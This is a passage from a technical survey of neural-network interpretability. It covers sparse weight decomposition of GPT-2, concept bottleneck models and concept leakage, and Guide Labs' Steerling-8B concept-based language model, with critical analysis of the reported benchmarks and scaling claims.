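The product creates a row of new units between the inputs and the outputs. Suppose a unit reads two inputs with weights 1 and 2, and writes to two outputs with weights 3 and −1. If the inputs are 5 and −1, its activation is 5 − 2 = 3, and it adds 9 to the first output and −3 to the second. Researchers can switch each unit off separately and search for circuits among them.

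Replacing one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small with a version that had half as many non-zero weights raised the loss by only 0.0009 and required 16,384 tokens of text. Transcoders needed about two million tokens to match the original that closely. Yan and colleagues also replaced single matrices in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B, and again needed far less text than transcoders.

The circuits also had fewer connections. One test was to continue a sentence with a later year, as in the example about demonstrations. A sparser version of the model, with a quarter of the original number of non-zero weights, needed 12,303 connections to do as well as it did before the researchers removed any units, while a transcoder needed 184,320. The comparison slightly favours the sparse matrices, because this version raised the loss by 0.008 and the transcoder raised it by only 0.0005.

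Much of the difference comes from the number of connections per unit. Each transcoder feature has 3,840, so the transcoder circuit contains 48 features. The sparse units have 768 on average, so the smaller circuit is equivalent to about 16 of them. A unit with 768 connections is still too complex to read by eye. In OpenAI's quote-closing circuit, the two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in total.

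Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, leaving about 32% as many non-zero weights. Small errors accumulated across the layers, and the loss reached 3.90. Fine-tuning the non-zero weights, without adding any new ones, lowered it to 3.44. They also trained a model of the same design from scratch with sparse weights, and it had a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. The decomposition and fine-tuning together used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1% as many.

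That figure excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, which is the saving one would expect from starting with a finished model. The sparse model in the comparison is also far denser than OpenAI's sparsest, and Yan and colleagues tested it partway through its planned training. Removing the sparse model's circuits hardly affected its answers on two of the four tasks, while the decomposed GPT-2 had working circuits for all four. The sparse model may not have learned those two tasks well enough to have a clear circuit.

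Replacing a whole MLP block also gave mixed results. The decomposition often needed fewer connections than a transcoder, but in several comparisons the two needed about the same number of units for a task.

A decomposed matrix produces outputs close to the original's, at least before fine-tuning, but its units need not be parts that the original model uses. Many different pairs of sparse matrices can approximate the same $W$, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units can depend on the sample of text, the starting point and the number of non-zero weights allowed. They labelled six units from the circuit for later years by having a language model read the texts that activated each one most, so the labels, like the early ratings of SoLU neurons, reflect only the strongest activations. Four units seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, one to punctuation and one to the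 names of species.

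## Predicting through concepts people chose: concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models have to base their answers on concepts that people chose, such as "black wings" or "bone spurs". This spares people from working out what the features mean, which they still have to do after refitting a classifier's last layer.

### From an image to concepts to an answer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) turned ordinary image networks into bottleneck models by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept. The layers up to that point (the concept part) predict the concepts from the image, and the remaining layers (the answer part) receive only those predictions. Training requires images labelled with both the concepts and the answer, but the finished model needs only the image.

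They compared three ways of training. In independent training, the two parts learn separately, and the answer part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the concept part learns first, and the answer part then learns from its predictions, including the mistakes. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \sum_j \text{concept loss}_j$$

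where $j$ runs over the concepts. If $\lambda$ is small, training can change what a concept neuron responds to whenever this improves the answer.

The first task was to grade arthritis severity from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second was to identify 200 bird species in the 11,788 photographs of the CUB dataset, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The unconstrained model has the same layers but no concept loss.

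| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Bird species correct | Bird concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Unconstrained | 0.441 | 82.5% | – |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse. Radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade, so a model loses little by ignoring everything else. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the unconstrained one. On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by over six points with the other two methods.

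Koh and colleagues also tried to read the concepts from the unconstrained bird model by fitting a simple classifier to its activations. The classifier got 9.3% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3.4% or less for the bottleneck models, which supports teaching a network the concepts during training. In another test, they gave each species its own kind of background and switched the backgrounds after training. The unconstrained model then misidentified 63% of the birds, while the joint bottleneck model misidentified 48%.

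### Correcting a concept by hand

Since the answer depends only on the concepts, a person who notices a wrong concept can correct it and have the answer part recalculate. Suppose a model gives crows and ravens these scores:

$$\text{crow} = 2 + 2\,\text{black} - 2\,\text{large}, \qquad \text{raven} = 2\,\text{black} + 2\,\text{large}$$

In a photograph of a raven, the concept part correctly predicts 1 for "black" but only 0.1 for "large". A birdwatcher sees that the bird is large and changes the 0.1 to 1.

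| | Large | Crow score | Raven score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | Crow (83%) |
| After correction | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Raven (88%) |

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying in the dataset's labels. Correcting two concepts per X-ray lowered the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, the independently trained model gave the best results, because its answer part had learned from true concept values. Corrections slightly harmed a joint model trained with $\lambda = 0.01$, whose concept neurons did not match the concepts well.

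Correcting groups of related attributes, such as all the wing colours, also made the bird models much more accurate. But Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic, since real people make mistakes and birds of one species can differ. To reduce noise in the labels, they had given every photograph of a species the same list of attributes, chosen by majority vote. Each species has a unique list, so correcting many attributes comes close to giving the model the species label.

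### How a concept can carry a second message

The concept part usually outputs a probability for each concept, and the answer part can use its exact value. That value can therefore carry information beyond the named concept, which is called leakage.

Suppose the model above had no concept for size. Crows and ravens are both black, so "black" alone can't separate them. But the concept part could output 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for ravens. A person would read both values as "black", while the answer part could calculate

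$$\text{crow's lead over raven} = 40 \times (\text{black} - 0.9)$$

The lead is +2 for crows and −2 for ravens, which gives the right species a probability of 88%.

Joint training rewards this. If the model outputs 0.95 for both birds, the average concept loss is 0.05 and the task loss is 0.69. With the second message, the concept loss rises to 0.11 but the task loss falls to 0.13. The total falls even with $\lambda = 1$, and Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$ for birds, which gives the concept loss much less weight.

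Leakage can also cause an accurate correction to make the prediction worse. If a person confirms that a raven is black by changing 0.85 to 1, the crow's lead becomes +4, and the model switches from "raven" to "crow", to which it assigns a probability of 98%. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes how leakage appears as extra structure in the distribution of a concept's activations. In this example, the activations for "black" would have separate peaks for the two species.

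Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a sequential model to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so the true concept labels were always "no" and should have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%. Its concept probabilities evidently showed how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, and the answer part learned which resemblances went with odd digits.

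Rounding every concept's probability to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.95 and 0.85. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding lowered accuracy to about 50% on artificial data, as it should have, because the concepts were unrelated to the answer. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) reports that rounding also made an ordinary bottleneck much less accurate at classifying birds.

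But many rounded concepts together can still carry a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues made meaningless concepts by randomly dividing images of digits according to weighted sums of their pixels. With 100 such concepts, a model could tell odd digits from even 78% of the time using rounded values and 92% using probabilities.

### Why the measured cost can be too low

Researchers usually measure the cost of a bottleneck by comparing its accuracy with that of an unconstrained model. If the bottleneck leaks, some of its accuracy comes from information that the concepts do not express, and the cost looks smaller than it is. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this on a small artificial task with three concepts:

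| What the answer part receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original data, with no bottleneck | 99.3% |
| Predicted concepts | 95.9% |
| True concepts | 74.5% |

Relying on the concepts alone lowers accuracy by nearly 25 points, although the bottleneck seems to lower it by 3.4. Squeezing the predictions into the range from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5% with the same concepts, so the measured loss of accuracy depended partly on this setting.

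The bird results have a similar problem. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes that annotators had marked in each photograph. The best one identified species with only 37.5% accuracy, about half that of typical bottleneck models. The attributes could support higher accuracy than this, because the annotations contain errors and yes-or-no labels leave out degrees of colour or shape. Still, the result suggests that much of the reported accuracy comes from something other than the named attributes.

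The high concept accuracy is also suspicious. Annotators' marks match the majority-vote labels only about 82% of the time, partly because many attributes are hidden in a given photograph. A careful observer might do somewhat better, since annotators also make mistakes. But Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models matched these labels about 97% of the time, which is hard to explain unless the models work partly by recognising the species and inferring its usual attributes.

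To find where the extra information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept could use. They trained models to predict only the concepts, then fitted a simple classifier to the concept scores. Its species accuracy was 72% when the concepts could draw on the whole bird, 43% when each depended on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and 16% with patches of 9 by 9. Smaller patches also made the concepts less accurate, so not all of the drop is due to leakage. Joint training raised the 33-pixel model's species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

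Even when a model uses small patches, it can predict a concept from the wrong part of the bird. In the 33-pixel model trained on majority-vote labels, the patch with the strongest response was near the correct part 80% of the time for concepts about the head, but only 18% of the time for concepts about the body. The model often used the head, which helps to identify the species, as evidence about the wings or tail. Training on per-photograph labels raised the figure for the body to 46%, but the figure for the tail was still only 8%.

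### Limiting how many concepts an answer uses

Labelling thousands of images by hand is expensive, so many newer models get their concepts from a language model. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) combines such concepts with a sparse final layer, which has 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class and is fitted in the same way as the refitted layers of Wong and colleagues. A sparse layer shortens explanations and can also limit leakage. Leakage is a risk because a large enough set of concepts can pass on all the information the network has encoded about an image, regardless of the concepts' names.

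Suppose a network summarises an image with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and an unconstrained classifier gives a class the score $3a + b$. A bottleneck replaces the numbers with two meaningless "concepts", $c_1 = a + b$ and $c_2 = a - b$. The final layer can recover the original score exactly:

$$2c_1 + c_2 = 2(a+b) + (a-b) = 3a + b$$

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) proved in *VLG-CBM* that this works in general when both layers only add up weighted inputs. A bottleneck with at least as many random concepts as there are numbers in the summary can reproduce, without error, any classifier that only adds up weighted inputs. For ResNet-50, 2,048 random concepts are enough.

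This also happens in practice. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports that bottlenecks of this kind were over 85% accurate on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, whether the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at a fixed number of effective concepts, or NEC:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{\text{non-zero weights in the final layer}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

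The paper's own model, VLG-CBM, uses a language model to propose concepts and an object detector to check which ones appear in each training image. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5, which means that each class uses five concepts on average. The first four rows use image features from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and the last row uses features from ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
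|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds (CLIP) | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds (ResNet-18) | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

On CIFAR-10, random concepts came close to the best accuracy when the NEC was large, but fell well behind when it was 5. Limiting the NEC therefore helps separate meaningful concepts from meaningless ones. It does not do so reliably, however, because in the last row random concepts beat the label-free model by 15 points. The ResNet-18 network had probably already learned to recognise these species, so even five random mixtures of its features would contain a lot of information about the species.

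Showing only the five most important concepts of a model that uses many more is not a substitute for training a model to use few. When Srivastava and colleagues removed all but the five largest weights per class from the label-free model, 49% of its bird predictions changed. For VLG-CBM, trained with an NEC of 5, only 0.12% changed.

Some designs limit the number of concepts used for each image rather than for each class. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) reports using an average of 21 concepts per ImageNet photograph, 0.7% of those available. Making more concepts available usually improves accuracy up to a point. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), 50 concepts gave reasonable accuracy, and accuracy improved little beyond about 300.

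NEC counts concepts but does not measure how much each one leaks. *Clarity* (2026) argues that a model can be sparse and accurate while relying on the wrong concepts. VLG-CBM's object detector searches each training image only for concepts that the language model listed for the image's true class, so the concept labels already contain hints about the class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a remaining source of leakage.

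*Concept Flow Models* (2026) instead arranges the concepts in a hierarchy of decisions, so each step can use only some of them. Random concepts then raise accuracy less than in an ordinary bottleneck. Merging steps loosens this restriction, and random concepts raise accuracy more.

### What more accurate designs give up

Concept embedding models give each concept more room. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, represent each concept by two vectors calculated from the image, $c^+$ for "present" and $c^-$ for "absent". The model estimates the probability $p$ that the concept is present and passes on a mixture:

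$$c = p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^-$$

A person can correct a concept with $p = 0.1$ by setting $p$ to 1, so that the model passes on only $c^+$. During training, the program makes such corrections to a random quarter of the concepts, which trains the part of the model that predicts the answer to respond to them.

Concept embedding models were at least about as accurate as unconstrained networks, including on a face-photograph task with only six concepts. But the concept probabilities no longer account for the answer, because two birds with identical probabilities can have different vectors, and the part of the model that predicts the answer uses the vectors.

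Saralajew and colleagues measured this gap in bird classification. The concept embedding model identified 76.9% of the species, but a classifier given only its concept probabilities identified 69.7%. With per-photograph labels, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. Blurring the body part that a concept describes changed the predicted species 19% of the time but lowered the concept's probability by only 0.034 on average, so a person watching the probabilities would often miss the reason for the change.

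*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) responds that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. It calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information without interfering with corrections. To encourage benign leakage, the paper adds a loss term that measures the model's error after all the named concepts are set to their true values.

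He tested this on birds, using only 22 named concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed activations was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck without them. It predicted the named concepts about as well as the independent bottleneck did, and still improved when he corrected them. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five activations with the largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points.

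This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to prevent corrections. Comparing the largest weights gives weaker evidence that the models make predictions in similar ways, because many small weights can together have more effect than a few large ones, as Wong and colleagues found in dense layers. The unnamed activations must matter a lot if they account for a difference of 26 points.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that if a model's concepts are incomplete, they can't fully explain its predictions even without leakage. But the answers of a model without leakage depend only on its named concepts, so a person can at least trace how it made a mistake. His design improves accuracy, but a person can no longer fully trace its mistakes through those concepts.

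Tapli and colleagues keep only named concepts and try to recover accuracy in other ways. They add a ReLU to the concept part so that the final layer can't undo that part. With this change, replacing relevant concepts with random words lowered accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes by about 25 points, whereas before it had made almost no difference. The ReLU also lowers accuracy with relevant concepts, so they train the final layer to match both the correct answers and the class scores of an unconstrained classifier.

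| | Bottleneck | With imitation | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes | 82.3% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Places365 (kinds of place) | 33.6% | 35.4% | 47.3% |

With a stronger image network, the gap on the ImageNet classes shrank to 0.4 points. Tapli and colleagues say researchers still need to check whether imitation brings leakage back, so it is unclear how much of the recovered accuracy comes from the concepts.

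De Santis and colleagues train an ordinary network first and then use a sparse autoencoder to find the concepts it has learned, rather than choosing concepts in advance. GPT-4.1 names each concept from example images and then marks whether it is present in each of about 1,000 images. They train a new bottleneck on these labeled images and report that it is more accurate than earlier bottlenecks at the same sparsity. *AnyBottle* (2026), which also needs no human concept labels, reports matching an unconstrained model on most of six datasets with a small set of selected concepts.

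Concepts taken from a trained network are more likely to be useful for the task, but they may not be the ones a radiologist or birdwatcher would use, and their names may be wrong. De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis, so they train a new concept layer on labelled images instead of using the autoencoder's latents directly. The labels still depend on GPT-4.1's judgement. To save money, they show it images in grids of 25, which is slightly less accurate than showing it one at a time.

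## Concept bottlenecks in a language model: Steerling-8B

A language model writes about almost everything, so it needs many more concepts than an image classifier, which can work with a few hundred. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters and over 33,000 named concepts. Guide Labs describes the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, and nearly all published results about it come from the company itself.

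Steerling-8B is a transformer with 32 layers and a concept module between the last layer and the output head, which scores every possible token. As a diffusion model, it fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64, in any order within a block, rather than predicting one token at a time from left to right. The concept module doesn't depend on diffusion, and Guide Labs also tested it on small models that predict the next token.

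### How the company built the concept library

Guide Labs used other models to write tens of thousands of concepts and mark them in over a trillion tokens of text, because there was too much work to do by hand.

The tagged data came from 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, split into 44 million chunks, mostly of about 150 to 256 tokens. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags, such as "fishing techniques" or "informational guide". This produced about 14 million different tags.

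A program then grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters. Mistral rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and about 17,000 clusters failed. It gave each of the others a short name and a one-sentence description. Merging near-duplicates left more than 33,000 concepts, such as "mindfulness and relaxation" and "fire behavior and resistance". The final list has 33,732 entries, including about 80 tones of writing. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts.

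Finally, Guide Labs trained a much smaller model on 2.3 million of the chunks to predict which concepts a chunk contains, then used it to label the 11 billion chunks of Steerling-8B's training text.

Guide Labs checked the labels by having Mistral rate how strongly each concept was present in its chunk, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). Concepts based on the original tags averaged 3.50, and those predicted by the smaller model averaged 2.94. Guide Labs counts a score of 2 ("weakly present") as a success. Mistral had also written the tags and names, so it may have failed to detect its own mistakes. However, on small samples, people gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

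A concept can have a fluent name without being something people recognise. Guide Labs therefore tested 100 concepts by showing nine people lists of words that were unusually common in the chunks for each concept, without showing them its name. In 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. They rated 27% as borderline and 17% as incoherent.

Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from related concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how Guide Labs chose them. Mistral had an advantage because it was given 50 to 100 tags from each cluster, while the people who wrote names were given only the word lists.

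The study is good evidence that Mistral can name a group of texts sensibly. It does not test whether Steerling-8B's activations match those names, and Guide Labs notes that it does not validate every concept individually.

### Splitting a token's score into concepts

The concept module rewrites the final hidden state, the list of 4,096 numbers that the last layer produces for a token, as a sum of three parts:

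$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

Each named concept $i$ has an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which the module calculates from $h$, and a vector $K_i$, which it learns during training. The module also has 101,196 "discovered" concepts that nobody named in advance, with activations $u_j$ and vectors $U_j$. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains after subtracting both sums from $h$.

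The output head calculates the score of a token $y$ by multiplying the hidden state by a vector $W_y$ and adding up the products. Multiplying a sum by a vector gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding:

$$\text{score}_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 2), and the vector for the token "loan" is (2, −1). The score is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, which could split as follows:

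| Part | Vector | Contribution to "loan" |
|---|---|---|
| "Banking" (named) | 0.8 × (2, 0.5) = (1.6, 0.4) | 2.8 |
| "Rivers" (named) | 0.1 × (−1, 4) = (−0.1, 0.4) | −0.6 |
| A discovered concept | 0.5 × (2, 2) = (1, 1) | 1.0 |
| Residual | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 4.0 |

Setting "banking" to zero and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the score of "loan" by exactly 2.8. The probability of "loan" also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, so it is not a simple sum of contributions from the parts.

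A sum over 135,000 concepts would be too long for a person to read, so in the last stage of training Guide Labs added a top-k step that keeps only the 32 named and 128 discovered concepts with the highest activations for each token. Each score then has at most 160 concept contributions, plus the residual.

The split is exact whether or not the concepts mean anything, because the residual makes up any difference. If the vector for "banking" were replaced with a meaningless one, (0, 1), it would contribute −0.8 and the residual would contribute 4.4. The total would still be 4. Unless someone edits a concept, the output head receives the same hidden state it would without the module. Steerling-8B is therefore not a strict bottleneck, unlike the original concept bottleneck models, whose answers depend only on the concept layer.

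Guide Labs had planned a stricter design. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a version in which the output head receives only the named and discovered parts. But when the company later compared the two designs in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the residual clearly raised the loss. It also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage, from about 36% to about 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Guide Labs kept the residual and tried to limit the model's reliance on it with dropout, which randomly sets some of the residual's values to zero during training. The dropout rate was 10% at first and 30% in the last stage.

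### Four losses and the use of true labels

The module needs further training signals to connect its concepts to their names, so Guide Labs adds three losses to the usual prediction loss.

The concept loss compares the named activations with the labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token, so the training program combines the activations $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at each token $t$ into the probability that it occurs at least once:

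$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t} (1 - k_{c,t})$$

Activations of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 at three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.82. If the concept is labelled as present, training pushes this number towards 1. But many weak activations can raise it about as much as a few strong ones. An activation of 0.01 at each of 150 tokens gives 0.78.

Ismail and colleagues say that a missing label means "unknown", not "absent". But the published formula treats missing labels as zeros, so if the labelling model misses a concept, training pushes that concept's activation down.

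The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to represent whatever the named ones leave out. In the example, if "banking" is labelled as present and "rivers" as absent, the labelled part is (2, 0.5). The discovered part should then equal (3, 2) − (2, 0.5) = (1, 1.5).

The independence loss penalises the module's discovered part for rising and falling together with its named part, because this suggests that both carry the same information. The reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the discovered part, so they do not directly change how the transformer computes the hidden state.

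The named activations are unreliable early in training, and the prediction loss can cause leakage. To limit both problems, the training program replaces the predicted named part with the one that the labels imply, every time at the start of training and half the time later on. These "true" labels are the smaller model's predictions.

When Guide Labs ended the substitution early in the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prediction was no worse, but the concepts matched their names less well. Mistral rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that its vector promotes most. The average rating was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the program kept using labels half the time.

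The model has no labels to draw on when people use it, so in the last stage Guide Labs gradually reduced the substitution to zero. The finished model scored 3.77 on the same measure. That score is reassuring about the vectors, but leakage occurs in the activations, and none of Guide Labs' four interpretability measures directly tests for leakage.

### What the concept module costs

The number of named concepts is fixed, so the module grows much more slowly than the transformer. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B.

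Guide Labs measured the module's effect on prediction by training matched models with and without it, for both next-token prediction and diffusion. The models were transformers with 10 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers trained several sizes at each of four compute budgets, estimated the lowest loss achievable at each budget, and fitted a curve to these losses. They conclude that the module adds a "small, fixed offset" to the loss that does not grow with scale. In earlier experiments by Ismail and colleagues, models with and without the module also had similar average accuracy on five benchmarks.

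Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with other open models of about the same size. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, accuracy on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, and the average on the other six.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6% | 44.4% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2% | 13.1% | 54.0% |
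| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3% | 17.4% | 54.6% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8% | 70.3% | 60.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0% | 48.7% | 61.9% |

Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B is within about 10% of the other models on average. Their mean score is 57.8%, and Steerling-8B's is about six percentage points lower, a gap of 11%. The company also says that Steerling-8B is ahead of the models trained with comparable compute. It beats two of the three models with about twice its compute, but only because of GSM8K. LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model, scores 10 points higher than Steerling-8B.

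These models differ in training data and in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the concept module. Guide Labs attributes some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses to other training choices. More than half of the tokens were hidden for much of the main training run, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The main run also included little mathematics. The last stage used a better mixture of text and hid fewer tokens, which raised accuracy from 29.8% to 46.4% on MMLU and from 14.0% to 44.4% on the math test GSM8K.

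### Whether the cost is fixed

The matched models provide better evidence about the module's cost, but their fitted curves are not parallel. This table shows how much the loss falls for every tenfold increase in compute, calculated from the published slopes, and the lowest loss that each kind of model could reach with unlimited size and data:

| Model | Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Estimated lowest loss (90% interval) |
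|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 12.9% | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | 14.9% | 1.19 (0.61–1.36) |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 15.3% | 1.94 (1.00–2.10) |

If the module imposed a fixed penalty, it would not lower the loss a model could eventually reach. Taken literally, these estimates mean that models with the module would overtake those without it. This is hard to believe because the module mainly rewrites a hidden state the transformer has already computed.

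Guide Labs suggests a more likely explanation, which is that in the smallest models the module is larger than the transformer and takes up compute that would otherwise improve prediction. These models therefore do unusually badly, and the curve looks steeper because the problem disappears in larger models. The results show no sign of a growing penalty in the range tested, but they are not good evidence that the remaining gap is constant.

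The comparison also covers a narrow range of compute. Guide Labs used larger compute budgets for the models with concepts because of the oversized module, and only two of the four budgets are the same for both kinds of model. The largest budget is 17 times the smallest without the module and 31 times with it, although the company describes the comparison as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the compute of the largest budget. Guide Labs did not train an 8-billion-parameter version without the module, so nobody has measured the module's effect at that size.

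The company tested whether results from the small models could predict Steerling-8B's loss. Its best curve predicted 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72, which makes the perplexity about 12% higher than predicted. A simpler curve with no minimum loss predicted 2.25. However, the small models were trained only on filtered web text, while Steerling-8B was also trained on mathematics, code and scientific papers.

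A successful prediction would help people plan larger models with a concept module. It would not show that the module reduces performance only slightly, because the curve comes only from models that have it.

### How much of the 84% comes from named concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model, reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. The later technical report gives 85.1% before the last training stage and 87.6% after it. The measure compares the sizes of the three parts of a score, ignoring whether each part is positive or negative:

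$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

In the "loan" example, the named concepts contribute 2.2 in total, the discovered concept 1.0 and the residual 0.8. The concept contribution is therefore 3.2/4 = 80%, with 55 percentage points coming from named concepts. If the named concepts contributed 0.2 and the discovered concept 3.0, the concept contribution would still be 80%, but only 5 points would come from named concepts.

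Guide Labs has not published this division for Steerling-8B. The discovered concepts could account for much of the total, because the reconstruction loss trains them to represent everything the named ones do not. Guide Labs calls the discovered part "residual features" on its page for the model's code.

An experiment by Guide Labs shows that the concept contribution can rise without any improvement in the named concepts. The company compared a full table of vectors for the discovered concepts with a compressed one. The concept contribution was about 90% with the full table and 80% with the compressed one, but the named concepts matched their names equally well in both cases. The company chose the compressed table because it is about 15 times smaller.

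Ignoring the signs can also make the residual look less important than it is. Suppose the named concepts add 10 to a score, the discovered concepts subtract 9, and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution is then 19/20, or 95%, even though the residual accounts for half of the final score of 2.

Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model and found that this changed its scores on several benchmarks only slightly. This is evidence that the named and discovered concepts together contain most of the information these tests require. Removing the discovered concepts as well would show how well the model works with named concepts alone.

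Discovered concepts can still be understandable. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs labels them by looking at the tokens each one promotes most. One promotes British spellings, another promotes words for "you" in six languages, and a third responds to broken text encoding. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model itself, most discovered concepts scored about 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for named concepts. A language model rated the two groups about equally clear.

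People have to interpret the discovered concepts after training, much as they do the latents of a sparse autoencoder. These concepts are therefore weaker evidence that the model predicts through concepts people chose.

### What happens before the last layer

The concept module runs after all 32 layers. A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, compares this design to passing the final hidden state through a sparse autoencoder. The post argues that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

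Changing a concept's activation does change the token scores, but the transformer may already have done the important computation before the concept module runs. If it solves an arithmetic problem in its earlier layers, the module could activate a concept for numbers without showing how the model got the answer.

In one of the company's own examples, someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and Steerling-8B warns about risk and recommends diversifying. The concepts that contribute most to one part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". They describe the subject and style of the answer, but not why the model advised against the idea.

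Steering gives some evidence about the earlier layers. Guide Labs tested 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's vector to the residual stream in the middle of the network and checking whether the model wrote about that concept. Mistral rated the texts from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept was present and on the quality of the writing.

| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
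| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, before the last training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after the last training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the writing was much worse. Before the last stage, it also failed completely for many of the rarer concepts. About a third never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. Guide Labs attributes this to the absence of such changes during training. Another possible reason is that the earlier layers represent these concepts differently from the output head, so the same vector would have little effect on them.

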